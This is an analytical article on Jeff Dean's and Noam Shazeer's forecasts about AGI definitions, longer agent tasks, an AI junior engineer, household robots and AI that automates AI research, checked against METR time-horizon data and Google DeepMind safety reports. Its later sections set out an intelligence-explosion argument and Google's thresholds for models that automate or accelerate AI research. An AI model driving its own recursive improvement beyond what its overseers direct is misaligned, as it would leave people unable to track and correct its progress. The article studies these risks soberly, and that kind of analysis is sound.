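# Jeff Dean on AGI, automated AI research and AI risk: his statements of 2023–2025 and how they have held up

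## Who Jeff Dean is and why he avoids the term AGI

Jeff Dean is an American computer scientist who worked at Google from 1999, when it had about 25 employees, until August 2026. He helped build the software that spreads Google's computing over thousands of machines, and later TensorFlow, a library for building neural networks, and the TPU, Google's chip for running them. In 2011 he co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning group. When Google's parent company, Alphabet, merged that group with the AI lab DeepMind in 2023, it made Dean chief scientist, according to Goldman's *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* (2024). He also became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's family of large AI models. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reports that he left on good terms to start a company with his longtime colleague Sanjay Ghemawat, and that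 Google invested in it. The company, Discovery Loop, aims to automate scientific research, according to 虎嗅网's *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), a Chinese report on his first public talk after leaving.

Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, joined Google in 2000 and left twice, returning in 2012 and 2024. He co-invented the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models.

### The statements and their dates

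Dean and Shazeer have made most of their statements about the future of AI on podcasts and at conferences, and neither has published a list of predictions. The longest conversation is Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with both men, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Dean also spoke at AI Ascent, an investors' event, in May 2025 (Sequoia Capital's *LIVE* is the transcript), and with Astro Teller, the head of Alphabet's research lab X, in The Moonshot Podcast's *Deep Dive*, released on August 22, 2025.

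In conversation, a forecast and a hope can sound nearly the same, but a forecast commits the speaker to something happening, while a hope commits the speaker only to wanting it or working on it. An answer to a hypothetical accepts the interviewer's scenario for the sake of argument and may not commit the speaker to anything. Dean moved from hope to forecast on one point within about twenty minutes. He told Patel that models could break a problem into five to ten steps and get it right perhaps 80% of the time. He then expressed a hope, saying that Google was "aspirationally" trying to reach 100 to 1,000 steps at 90%. Later he used the same numbers to describe what models "two to three generations from now are going to be capable of". He broke off and restarted that sentence, but it is a forecast because events can prove it wrong.

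Patel published that conversation on February 12, 2025, but recorded it in about the third week of December 2024. In it, Dean mentions that 15,000 people were at NeurIPS, the big machine-learning conference, "last week", and that Google had released its Deep Research tool "like a week ago". NeurIPS ended on December 15, and Deep Research came out on December 11. The recording date matters for the deadlines Dean gives. When he said that something was plausible "in the next year or two years", his two years ran out in December 2026, not in February 2027.

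| Date | Speaker and occasion | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Dean, at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference (Goldman) | A couple more generations of scaling will help a lot, after which AI will need algorithmic breakthroughs | Forecast without a date |
| December 2024 | Dean, to Patel | Models will handle tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps, 90% of the time | Hope, then a forecast for two to three model generations ahead |
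| December 2024 | Dean, to Patel | A researcher describes an idea and the system writes the experimental code | Hedged forecast: "a lot of progress" is plausible in one to two years |
| December 2024 | Dean, to Patel | Automated search lets researchers vet ideas 100 times faster | Hope, in the form of an "if" |
| December 2024 | Shazeer, to Patel | An explosion of capabilities, faster and faster, is "quite possibly" ahead | Answer to a hypothetical |
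| December 2024 | Shazeer, to Patel | "A lot of acceleration" is coming | Forecast without a figure or a date |
| May 2025 | Dean, at AI Ascent (Sequoia Capital) | AI will work at the level of a junior engineer | Forecast |
| August 2025 | Dean, on The Moonshot Podcast | Models already beat the average person at most non-physical tasks | Claim about the present |

No AGI timeline from 2023, Dean's first year as chief scientist, has turned up. That is only weak evidence that he never gave one, since many conference talks have no transcript.

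In July 2024, Dean said that more data and computing power would not be enough by themselves. Goldman reports him saying that a couple more generations of scaling would take models considerably farther, but that "some additional algorithmic breakthroughs" would eventually be needed. He had in mind a model that can imagine several plausible outputs and reason its way to the one that makes the most sense, which would make it more reliable.

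Dean probably didn't mean this as a warning that scaling was about to stall. Five months later he told Patel that the gains from one Gemini generation to the next came at least as much from better algorithms, architectures and training data as from hardware and scale. On that view, needing new algorithms is normal. He also said that Google now had "a bunch of techniques" for getting better answers out of a trained model by using more computation while it answers, including letting it explore several solutions. That is close to what he had asked for in July. The forecast is hard to judge because people can disagree about whether these techniques count as a breakthrough, and because algorithms and computing power improve together, so nobody can see what scaling alone would have done.

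### AGI and the average person

Dean mostly avoids the term AGI (artificial general intelligence), which refers to AI with broad human-level ability. When Patel asked whether Google would still be an information-retrieval company if it was building an AGI, Dean talked about organizing the world's information and did not use the term. That same month, Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) gave AGI less than a page in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. They noted that it has many definitions, praised the people trying to clarify them, and wrote that they would "not discuss AGI further" because their subject was current and near-term systems.

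On The Moonshot Podcast, in a chapter about computers becoming "smarter" than humans, Dean said he steers away from the subject because people's definitions differ so much that the difficulty of the problem varies "by like factors of a trillion". He did not derive the number, and it is surely a figure of speech. Dean, who wrote his undergraduate thesis on neural networks in 1990, told Patel that they needed about a million times more computing power before they began to work on real problems, and a trillion is a million times larger than that.

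He then said that current models were probably already "better than the average person at most tasks" that involve no physical activity, according to Storyboard18, an Indian news site. He added that they still failed at many things and were not at the level of human experts in some. He said that being better than the world's best expert at every task would be a very different definition of AGI.

Dean's claim about the average person can be compared with Google DeepMind's own scale. *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rates a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. Physical tasks do not count, which fits Dean's wording. A general system at Level 1, "Emerging", is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. At Level 2, "Competent", it matches at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive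 tasks. Level 3, "Expert", requires the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and Level 4 requires the 99th. At Level 5, the system outperforms everyone.

The word "skilled" matters most when few people have the skill. Morris and colleagues specify that from Level 2 upward the comparison is only with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing leaves out people who cannot write English. Suppose that a share *s* of all adults has some skill, and that everyone who has it outperforms everyone who lacks it. The median skilled adult then outperforms all of the unskilled and half of the skilled, or 1 − *s*/2 of the population. For something nearly everybody can do, such as following a simple recipe, *s* is close to 1 and the median skilled adult is about average. If one adult in ten has the skill, the median skilled adult is at the 95th percentile of the population, while the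 average person is at the 50th and cannot do the task.

Dean's explanation shows that he was comparing the models with people who are unskilled at a task. "Most people are not that good at a random task" they have never done before, he said, according to Storyboard18. Taken literally, his claim supports a rating of Level 1, "Emerging AGI", but not Level 2. Morris and colleagues had already put ChatGPT and its rivals at Level 1 in September 2023. Dean may well have thought that the models of 2025 were far better than that, but the scale has no separate level for the wide range between "somewhat better than an unskilled human" and the median professional.

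In a paper Dean co-wrote, Cuéllar and colleagues left out the word "skilled" when they summarized the scale. They described the thresholds by the portion of people a system outperforms, with "competent" at more than 50%, so a system that beats the average person at most tasks would be Competent. Morris and colleagues write that Competent AGI is probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI, including that of their co-author Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. By the summary, then, Dean's August 2025 statement amounted to announcing that AGI had arrived, but by the original scale, which compares systems with skilled people, it did not. This discrepancy illustrates his complaint about definitions better than the example he gave.

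Other definitions would classify the same model differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do such a wide range of tasks, a standard that Morris and colleagues place at Level 1. OpenAI's charter requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues place at Level 4. One test proposed by the AI critic Gary Marcus is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which no chatbot can do without a body. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated person as its standard and excludes motor skills and specialized professional expertise. A model that outperforms the average person at office work but has no body is AGI by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition, fails Marcus's kitchen test, and may or may not meet the other definitions.

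What people count as AGI also changes over time. Oriol Vinyals, who led Gemini with Dean and Shazeer, said in a June 2026 interview that many people would have called today's models AGI if they had seen them seven years earlier. He now finds that the models lack the ability to keep learning from real experience, according to 凤凰网科技's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026).

### The missing date

Critics can fairly complain that by refusing to talk about AGI, Dean avoids ever being wrong about when it arrives. As chief scientist he sees unreleased models, so outsiders would like to have his estimate. Some of his closest colleagues do give one. Legg said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2023 that he saw even odds of AGI by 2028, a date he had stood by for more than a decade. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, said in Davos in January 2026 that he still saw about a 50% chance by the end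 of the decade. In June he made a grander but less exact prediction, saying in a talk reported by Stanford GSB (2026) that ten years from now people will realize that they "were standing in the foothills of the singularity".

But Legg and a critic could examine the same model in 2028 and each conclude they were right, because the definition attached to his date leaves room for dispute. Morris and colleagues concede that classifying systems without ambiguity would take a standardized benchmark, which did not exist when they wrote. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well an outside judge could apply various definitions of AGI, gives their scale only partial credit on this point, because the link between human percentiles and levels needs further specification and there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or choosing the benchmarks. *Measuring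 Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the scale, still describes a lack of empirical grounding.

Narrower forecasts are easier to check than forecasts about AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends giving up on AGI as a milestone and tracking specific dangerous capabilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI research, because they offer "clearer metrics for progress and risk". Dean's forecast of an AI junior engineer is narrower in this way. In 2026 he judged that it had largely held up, as reported by 张 in *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean：AI已达初级工程师水平*. But he was assessing his own forecast, and "junior engineer", like AGI, has no official test. Even a narrow forecast is easy to check only if it comes with a resolution criterion, an observable fact that would settle it, and Dean seldom supplied one.

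Dean's argument about definitions is a good reason to avoid the word AGI but a weaker reason to avoid giving a date, because he could have picked one definition, such as Level 2 on his own company's scale, and given a year for that. He also had at least one chance to answer a question that didn't use the term. Patel asked him to consider a world in which AI goes from a pretty good machine-learning researcher to superhuman intelligence between two Gemini releases. Shazeer said he was probably in the camp that expects a lot of acceleration. Dean replied that models would keep getting substantially better over the next few generations, returned to his example of 100 to 1,000 steps, and gave no year for anything superhuman.

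Dean probably avoids the term AGI more out of temperament than over semantics. When Patel complained that he was underselling automated programmers, Dean replied, "I just don't like to hype things that aren't done yet." He was similarly cautious about products. In 2024 Google said that the technology of Project Astra, its prototype of an assistant that sees through a phone's camera, would come to the Gemini app later that year. When asked about it in July, Dean said only that he hoped to get something to test users by the end of the year, Goldman reports.

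## Forecasts about longer tasks, an AI junior engineer and robots

Dean's forecast about longer tasks was the most quantitative prediction he made to Patel. He predicted that models would go from completing about ten steps with 80% success in December 2024 to completing 100 or 1,000 steps with 90% success two to three generations later. The success rate would rise by only ten percentage points, but each step would have to become much more reliable because the tasks would have so many more steps.

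### How reliable each step has to be

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the model gets each one right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, the model gets the whole task right with probability *p*ⁿ. Solving for *p* with Dean's figures gives the reliability of a single step.

| Steps | Success on the whole task | Success per step | Errors per step |
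|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 97.8% | 2.2%, or 1 in 45 |
| 100 | 90% | 99.895% | 0.105%, or 1 in 950 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 99.9895% | 0.0105%, or 1 in 9,500 |

The error rate per step has to fall about 21-fold for 100-step tasks and about 210-fold for 1,000-step tasks. The December 2024 model would finish a 100-step task 11% of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in five billion attempts.

Real work is more forgiving than this because a model can run its code, see a test fail and fix the mistake. If it repairs a share *c* of its mistakes before they do any harm, only the remaining 1 − *c* count. A model that makes mistakes as often as the 2024 one would still reach Dean's 100-step target if it repaired 95% of them, and the 1,000-step target if it repaired 99.5%. Trying several approaches at once helps too. In a July 2026 interview at Startup School, an event run by the startup investor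 Y Combinator, Dean recommended setting several agents to work on the same problem, having another agent judge which attempts look promising, and dropping the rest, according to a Chinese account of the interview (Roger, 2026, *Jeff Dean:AI 創業的 1% 法則*).

Mistakes also cluster on particular tasks. The nonprofit METR publishes its tests of AI agents on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and runs each task six times. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, about 3% of the tasks, rather than two-thirds, would have had six straight successes or six straight failures. So GPT-5's failures came mostly from tasks it couldn't do at all, and much less from small errors adding up.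 That fits Dean's explanation in July 2026 that performance starts to drop suddenly once a model moves outside the kinds of work it was trained on.

### Has Gemini 4 reached 100 steps?

Patel had asked about the years "between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5", so Dean was probably counting generations by whole numbers. Counting from Gemini 2.0, Gemini 4 is two generations on and Gemini 5 will be three, so the forecast can be tested now, although Dean's range allows one more generation. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on September 30, 2026, and presented it as a model for real-world coding, office work and cyber defense.

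Nobody has published a test in Dean's units, and he never defined a step. The nearest measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, records their times, and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent runs, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's idea of a long task is close to Dean's, because it excludes work that splits trivially into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour math problems, for example, still count as one-hour tasks.

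*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025. But METR's headline number uses a 50% success rate, and Dean promised 90%. METR also reports an 80% horizon but nothing higher, because measuring very high reliability would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

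METR's method allows a rough conversion. Its curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so going from 50% to 90% success takes about 1.6 times as many halvings of the task length as going from 50% to 80%. If a model had a 50% horizon of 27 hours and an 80% horizon a tenth as long, its 90% horizon would be about 42 minutes. If the 80% horizon were a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon would be about two hours. If each step takes a skilled person one minute, these 90% horizons correspond to about 40 to 125 steps, around the bottom of Dean's range. With five-minute steps, even the best models fall far short of that range.

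The level of these estimates is less certain than their trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Dean forecast a level, so this uncertainty weakens his forecast more than it would a claim about the speed of progress.

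The evidence on Gemini from benchmarks differs greatly from the evidence from daily work. gentic.news reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which METR added to its page in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, with an uncertainty range of 52 minutes to 2 hours 39 minutes. At a minute per step, that is about 90 steps, already well above ten. Gemini 4 should do better on the same kind of test.

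Google's data on work inside the company look much worse. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of 80% horizons with figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. One estimate, for the best models of September 2026, was 26.7 hours, or 177 times Google's internal figure, which puts the internal figure at about nine minutes. The same comparison gives about twelve minutes for OpenAI. If each step takes a minute, nine minutes is about nine steps, roughly the number Dean had given for the models of 2024.

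That comparison is probably too harsh on Gemini 4. People at work give models vague requests and sometimes impossible ones, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of the requests of a given length were impossible, no model could reach 80% on them. A horizon of a few minutes is also imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If work at Google follows the same pattern, a modest improvement could turn nine minutes into half an hour.

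Diana Hu, who interviewed Dean at Startup School, said that everyone had seen agents go wrong around step 30 or 40. Dean agreed that agents sometimes stop after about ten interactions with their tools. A tool interaction is not the same as a sub-problem, and he said "sometimes", but three months before Gemini 4 Argon came out, he was clearly not describing agents that could get through 1,000 steps with 90% reliability. The lower end of his forecast is plausible for the best models on well-specified tasks with short steps. The upper end has not come true, and it would take Gemini 5 to make it true.

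### The AI junior engineer

Dean made the junior engineer forecast alone, at AI Ascent. People often attribute it to him and Shazeer together and trace it to their interview with Patel five months earlier. At AI Ascent, an audience member asked how far away we were from an AI "operating 24/7 at the level of a junior engineer". "Not that far," Dean said. The interviewer, his former colleague Bill Coughran, asked whether that meant six weeks or six years. Dean said he would claim it was "probably possible in the next year-ish".

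Later accounts have made this forecast sound firmer than it was. In its introduction to the transcript, Sequoia Capital wrote that Dean predicted "we will have" such systems within a year. According to Roger, by July 2026 Hu was reminding Dean that he had said AI was already at that level. Dean predicted only that the capability would probably exist by about the middle of 2026. He did not predict that companies would be using it widely by then, or that it would come from Google.

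A second questioner asked what was still missing besides better code generation. Dean said a virtual engineer would have to know how to run tests, debug performance problems and use the tools human engineers use. People learn this from experienced colleagues or from documentation, and he expected an AI to be good at reading documentation and trying things in virtual environments. He said he didn't know how far this would take it, but it seemed like "pretty far".

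"The level of a junior engineer" could mean at least three things. An AI might finish the kind of well-specified coding tasks a company gives a new hire. It might work unattended for days, as "24/7" suggests. Or it might do the whole job, so that a company could leave the position unfilled.

| What would count | AI in general, mid-2026 | AI in general, December 2026 | Gemini, mid-2026 | Gemini, December 2026 |
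|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing well-specified coding tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to an hour or so | Yes |
| Working unattended for days | Not shown | Close, where answers are checkable | Not shown | Not shown |
| Replacing a junior hire | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Models had started doing well-specified coding tasks well before the deadline. In December 2024 Dean told Patel about an outside user who had asked an experimental Google model, in about a paragraph, for a database system written in C. The model produced a parser, a query planner and a storage format, and the result could handle simple queries. By the spring of 2026, METR's tests provided good, fairly direct evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro could do a new hire's smaller assignments. The model had an 80% horizon of an hour and a half, and METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with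 little knowledge of the project could do in two hours. The people METR times are more experienced than a junior engineer, with about five years of relevant work on average, which makes the comparison harder for the models. Some models from other companies were further ahead. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

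Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is among the leading models for coding and office work. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an automated audit of the launch claims, counted 19 benchmarks in Google's comparison with three rival models. Argon led outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five. Google had measured Argon's score itself on ten of them. Only one headline claim, a lead on the Vals Index, had an outside check. That lead held, by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its chart. 杨 (2026), in *谷歌反击！Gemini 4 Argon性能比肩Astra，成本仅60%*, also judged Argon to be level with OpenAI's Astra, at 60% of the cost.

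It is harder to establish whether the models can work unattended. In December 2024 Dean imagined systems that would work for ten minutes and perhaps come back after five with a question. A 27-hour horizon, equivalent to more than three working days for a skilled person, is far beyond that. But a model fails half the time on tasks at its 50% horizon, so someone has to check its work. An engineer who works around the clock also has to notice when a task has gone wrong without an automatic test. Kinniment and colleagues included some tasks of this kind, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing evaluations is not junior work, though, so that result is better evidence about the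 limits of the models' judgment than about Dean's forecast.

Replacing a junior engineer takes more than the ability to complete longer tasks. METR cautions that even an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate jobs, since most jobs involve other people, knowledge of the project and goals that no program can score. By late 2024, Google had tried to supply some of that knowledge. Dean told Patel that the company had trained a Gemini model further on its internal code. He also said that, according to chief executive Sundar Pichai, AI was generating 25% of the characters added to Google's code base, with human oversight. That share is a poor measure of engineering ability, because it could rise to 100% while a person still decided on every change and no model ever worked alone for an hour.

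Dean assessed the forecast himself at Startup School in July 2026. He said that models had improved a lot at longer coding tasks and were now clearly quite capable. Roger reports that Dean considered the forecast quite accurate, depending on what one means by a junior engineer. If anything, Dean thought he had underestimated the progress, because agents had improved faster than he expected at complex tasks and outside coding. He also described work that closely matches one of the skills on his 2025 list. He and Ghemawat had been speeding up some of Google's low-level software, and they wrote instructions that taught a model to measure the code's speed, change the code, measure again and repeat. He said this seemed to work well on some problems.

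Two very experienced engineers had to write those instructions, and junior engineers also learn from such guidance. The need for these instructions fits Dean's remark in the same interview that agents do best when the specification is clear. His example was translating a program from Python to Go, where the old program defines exactly what the new one should do and its tests show whether the new one works as it should.

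So Dean's verdict is fair if a junior engineer is someone who completes assignments that a more senior colleague has spelled out. But his standard was looser than his questioner's, and his assessment left out "24/7". His forecast was at least several months too early on that part of the question. "Probably possible" within "year-ish" allows for a delay of that size, and Dean came much closer than anyone who expected AI to remain a tool for completing lines of code.

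### Twenty useful things in a messy room

Dean made his robot forecast earlier in the same talk, after Coughran said that some AI agents looked like vaporware. Dean said that robots in messy environments "kind of don't quite work today", but that in the next year or two they would begin to manage 20 useful things in a room like the one he was speaking in. He expected that to lead to products that could do those 20 things. Manufacturers would then make them ten times cheaper, and the robots would learn from experience to do a thousand things.

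Dean set a deadline only for the 20 things, and it runs until May 2027, so the forecast is still open. It covers robots in general, so either Google's Gemini Robotics models or a rival's system could fulfill it. Dean gave no success rate, which matters as much for a household robot as the number of chores. A robot that manages each of 20 chores 90% of the time will get through the whole list without a failure only about one time in eight.

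A fair test would put a robot in a cluttered room it has never seen, give it 20 different useful chores, and count how many it finishes without a person controlling it or helping. A film of the same chores in the developer's own laboratory would not be enough, because Dean's forecast was about messy rooms and a developer can arrange a laboratory to suit the robot. Dean said only that robots would "start to be able to" do this, so a robot that finished each chore more than half the time would probably meet the forecast. The thousand-chore robot at a tenth of the price would need a separate forecast with its own date.

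## AI that automates AI research

Dean expected AI to speed up the research that produces the next AI model. In the December 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked what a Google researcher's work would look like in a year or two. Dean imagined a researcher telling the system to explore an idea like the one in a given paper, but with a different type of neural network. The system would write the experimental code, the researcher would look it over, and the system would run it. Dean called this a "nice dream direction" and thought it "plausible in the next year or two years" that people would make a lot of progress on it.

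### How the search would work

Google's researchers already do such a search by hand. They try many ideas on small models, test the successful ones on medium-sized models and then in larger experiments, and build the final model with those that still help. Dean said it was very helpful to have a version of the problem at a thousandth of full scale, vet 100,000 ideas on it, and scale up the promising ones. He said it would be "really, really good" if researchers could do this 100 times faster by "gently steering" an automated search.

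Dean didn't specify what he meant by "a thousandth", and the total computation needed for those 100,000 tests depends on it. If each test uses a thousandth of the computation of a full training run, together they use as much as 100 full runs. But the computation needed for training grows with both the size of the model and the amount of data. If each test trains a model a thousand times smaller on a thousand times less data, it needs only about a millionth of the computation of a full run, and all 100,000 tests together use about a tenth of one full run.

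Shazeer explained why it helps to try so many ideas. He joked that a brilliant machine-learning idea that is "just certain to work" has a 2% chance of working. If ideas succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* ideas works is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 87% for 100 ideas. On average, two of 100 ideas would work, or 20 of 1,000, and the chance that all 1,000 fail is negligible.

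In practice ideas are not independent. A hundred variations on one mistaken idea will all fail, and ideas from a single language model may resemble each other more than ideas from a hundred researchers do. The small-scale tests also give wrong results. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 ideas are good, and the tests pass 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. The lab then has 1,800 good ideas and 4,900 bad ones to put through more expensive tests, so almost three-quarters of the remaining candidates are bad. When ideas are easy to generate, much of the work moves to the later stages.

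Patel asked Dean and Shazeer to suppose that the world's AI researchers have a 10% chance each year of a breakthrough as big as the Transformer, and that automation makes them a thousand times more numerous. Dean suggested, "A breakthrough a day?" and Shazeer replied, "Maybe." Patel's numbers give about 100 breakthroughs a year, or one every three or four days. This assumes that breakthroughs increase in proportion to the number of researchers, but many researchers would presumably find the same things.

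### What does not speed up

Shazeer said that experiments at the largest scale are "the one thing that doesn't speed up." A lab can't repeat its biggest training run many times to see what made the difference, he said, so a group of brilliant people has to study the result to work out why it did or didn't succeed. Dean replied that more and better hardware would help.

This bottleneck can greatly limit the overall speedup. If the largest experiments take up a share *f* of the time needed to produce a new model, and everything else becomes 100 times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1/(*f* + (1 − *f*)/100), by Amdahl's law. If those experiments take up half the time, the process becomes about twice as fast. If they take up a fifth, it becomes 4.8 times as fast, and if they take up a twentieth, about 17 times. Dean's hundredfold figure was for the search for ideas, so new models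 would arrive much less than 100 times as often.

Successful ideas also have to work together. Patel asked how often they don't, and Shazeer answered "50% of the time". Dean added that researchers never try to combine most ideas, because the initial results disappoint. He said that a better way to handle video, for example, might interact unexpectedly with a change in how the model updates its parameters. A faster search for ideas makes this problem bigger, since ten improvements form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

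Mistakes in neural networks are also easy to miss. Dean said the networks tolerate so much noise that researchers can set things up wrong in many ways and the network will still work. According to Shazeer, most bugs do nothing, some make the model worse, and some make it better, which amounts to a discovery. An AI that writes thousands of experiments will also write some bugs, and those that make a model only slightly worse are hard to catch with an automatic test.

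Dean was especially keen to speed up chip design. He said that designing a chip took about 150 people 12 to 18 months, and that TSMC then needed three to five months to manufacture it. He wanted a few people to do the design using an automated search. Designers would then have to predict the needs of machine learning only six to nine months ahead, instead of two years or more.

If a chip takes 18 months to design and four to manufacture, the cycle takes 22 months. If AI made design instantaneous, manufacture would still take four months, so the cycle could become at most 22/4 = 5.5 times faster. With 12 months of design and five of manufacture, the limit is 17/5 = 3.4 times. These limits apply only to hardware. Shazeer and Dean both pointed out that work on algorithms "can move fast", and Dean added that new algorithms can run on existing chips.

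### Patel's argument for an intelligence explosion

Patel combined faster software research and faster chip design into an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an ever-increasing rate:

1. Each Gemini model helps find better algorithms, which make the next model easier to train.
2. AI also cuts the time needed to design better chips to weeks or months.
3. Better models do both jobs better, so each jump in capability takes less time than the last. In Patel's example, one jump takes two years, and jumps of equal size then take six months, three months and one month.
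4. AI therefore reaches superhuman intelligence much sooner than its earlier pace would suggest.

The argument depends mainly on the shrinking intervals. If the first of the faster jumps takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of jumps fits into a year, because 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 12 months. But Patel himself said that training runs take three to five months. If every jump needs a new run of four months, the intervals stop shrinking at four months and the pace settles at three jumps a year, which would still be extremely fast. The intervals could even grow if good ideas became harder to find more quickly than AI got better at finding them.

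Shazeer expected much of the "takeoff" in the very near future to come from inference-time compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. He estimated that a dollar buys a million tokens, or pieces of words, from a large model. That made a model about 100 times cheaper than reading a paperback and at least a million times cheaper than hiring a software engineer, so developers could spend far more on each answer. This could improve models quickly without a new training run, but it isn't a feedback loop. Unless computation became cheaper, the gains would run out once an answer cost as much as the engineer.

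Patel asked whether an explosion of capabilities was possible, noting that it was "not a sure thing". Shazeer said "Quite possibly." Dean said "Yeah" and went straight on to discuss getting models to handle 100 or 1,000 steps instead of ten. It's unclear whether he was agreeing or just acknowledging the question, but his answer was relevant because an AI that does research without help has to complete long chains of steps. Neither man disputed Patel's premises or gave a date for an explosion.

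Later in the interview, Patel asked how much computation the world would use for running AI models in 2030. Shazeer said that world GDP would "almost certainly" go up by two orders of magnitude because of all the "artificial engineers working on improving things". If he meant this would happen by 2030, the world economy would have to grow about 115% a year for six years, doubling every 11 months. At 3% a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 156 years.

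Shazeer may not have meant that world GDP would grow 100-fold by 2030. Patel advertises "100x world GDP soon" in his introduction to the episode, but Shazeer never said "soon" and gave no year for the increase. He did say that energy problems would probably be solved "by that point", when the discussion was about 2030. If he meant 2030 for GDP too, his claim already looks very unlikely to come true. The world economy has grown by only a few percent a year since the interview, so it would now have to more than triple every year until the end of 2030.

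Dean replied, "I'm not sure I agree completely." He called Shazeer's reasoning an interesting thought experiment and said getting even partway there would take a lot of computation. The hundredfold forecast is therefore Shazeer's alone.

### What Google's systems have done since

By August 2025 Dean was making a stronger claim, saying on The Moonshot Podcast that AI was already close to outpacing people at making breakthroughs "in some domains". Google had announced three systems that year that suggest which domains he may have meant.

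AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, comes closest to the automated search that Dean and Shazeer described. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve simplified a circuit for an upcoming TPU. It also made an important computation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Gemini therefore helped speed up its own training, but a 1% cut saves only a little more than a day in a four-month run. At 1% per generation, doubling the speed of training would take about 70 generations. The chip result was also much more modest than Dean's hope of replacing most of a 150-person design process.

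In July 2025 Gemini Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The result was impressive, but it showed mathematical skill rather than an ability to make breakthroughs, because the problems already had solutions. AI co-scientist, from February 2025, is a group of Gemini agents that propose, criticize and rank scientific hypotheses. In two days it proposed an explanation of how certain virus-like pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after years of work but had not yet published it. They had also tested it in the laboratory, which AI co-scientist could not do. The qualification "some domains" was sensible, because AlphaEvolve can score thousands of programs automatically,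 while testing a hypothesis about bacteria still requires waiting for them to grow.

Google also checks whether its models can automate AI research, because it regards that ability as a potential source of severe risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives two thresholds. A model reaches the automation threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration threshold if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

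Gemini 3 Pro reached neither threshold. Google gave it five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take people several hours each, and allowed it 16 two-hour attempts at each. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others. Its overall score was "substantially below" the level at which Google would worry that a threshold was near.

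This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't replace a research team, but weaker evidence that it couldn't accelerate research. Google DeepMind argued that a model so far from automating research could not yet speed up AI progress substantially. But in Dean's version of automated research, people keep directing the work, and it could become much faster even if AI couldn't replace any team. To measure acceleration directly, Google would have to compare how quickly its models improve with and without AI's help.

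Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the research tests, but Google considered it too inconsistent to qualify, according to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research and that some components "are getting automated, but humans remain involved".

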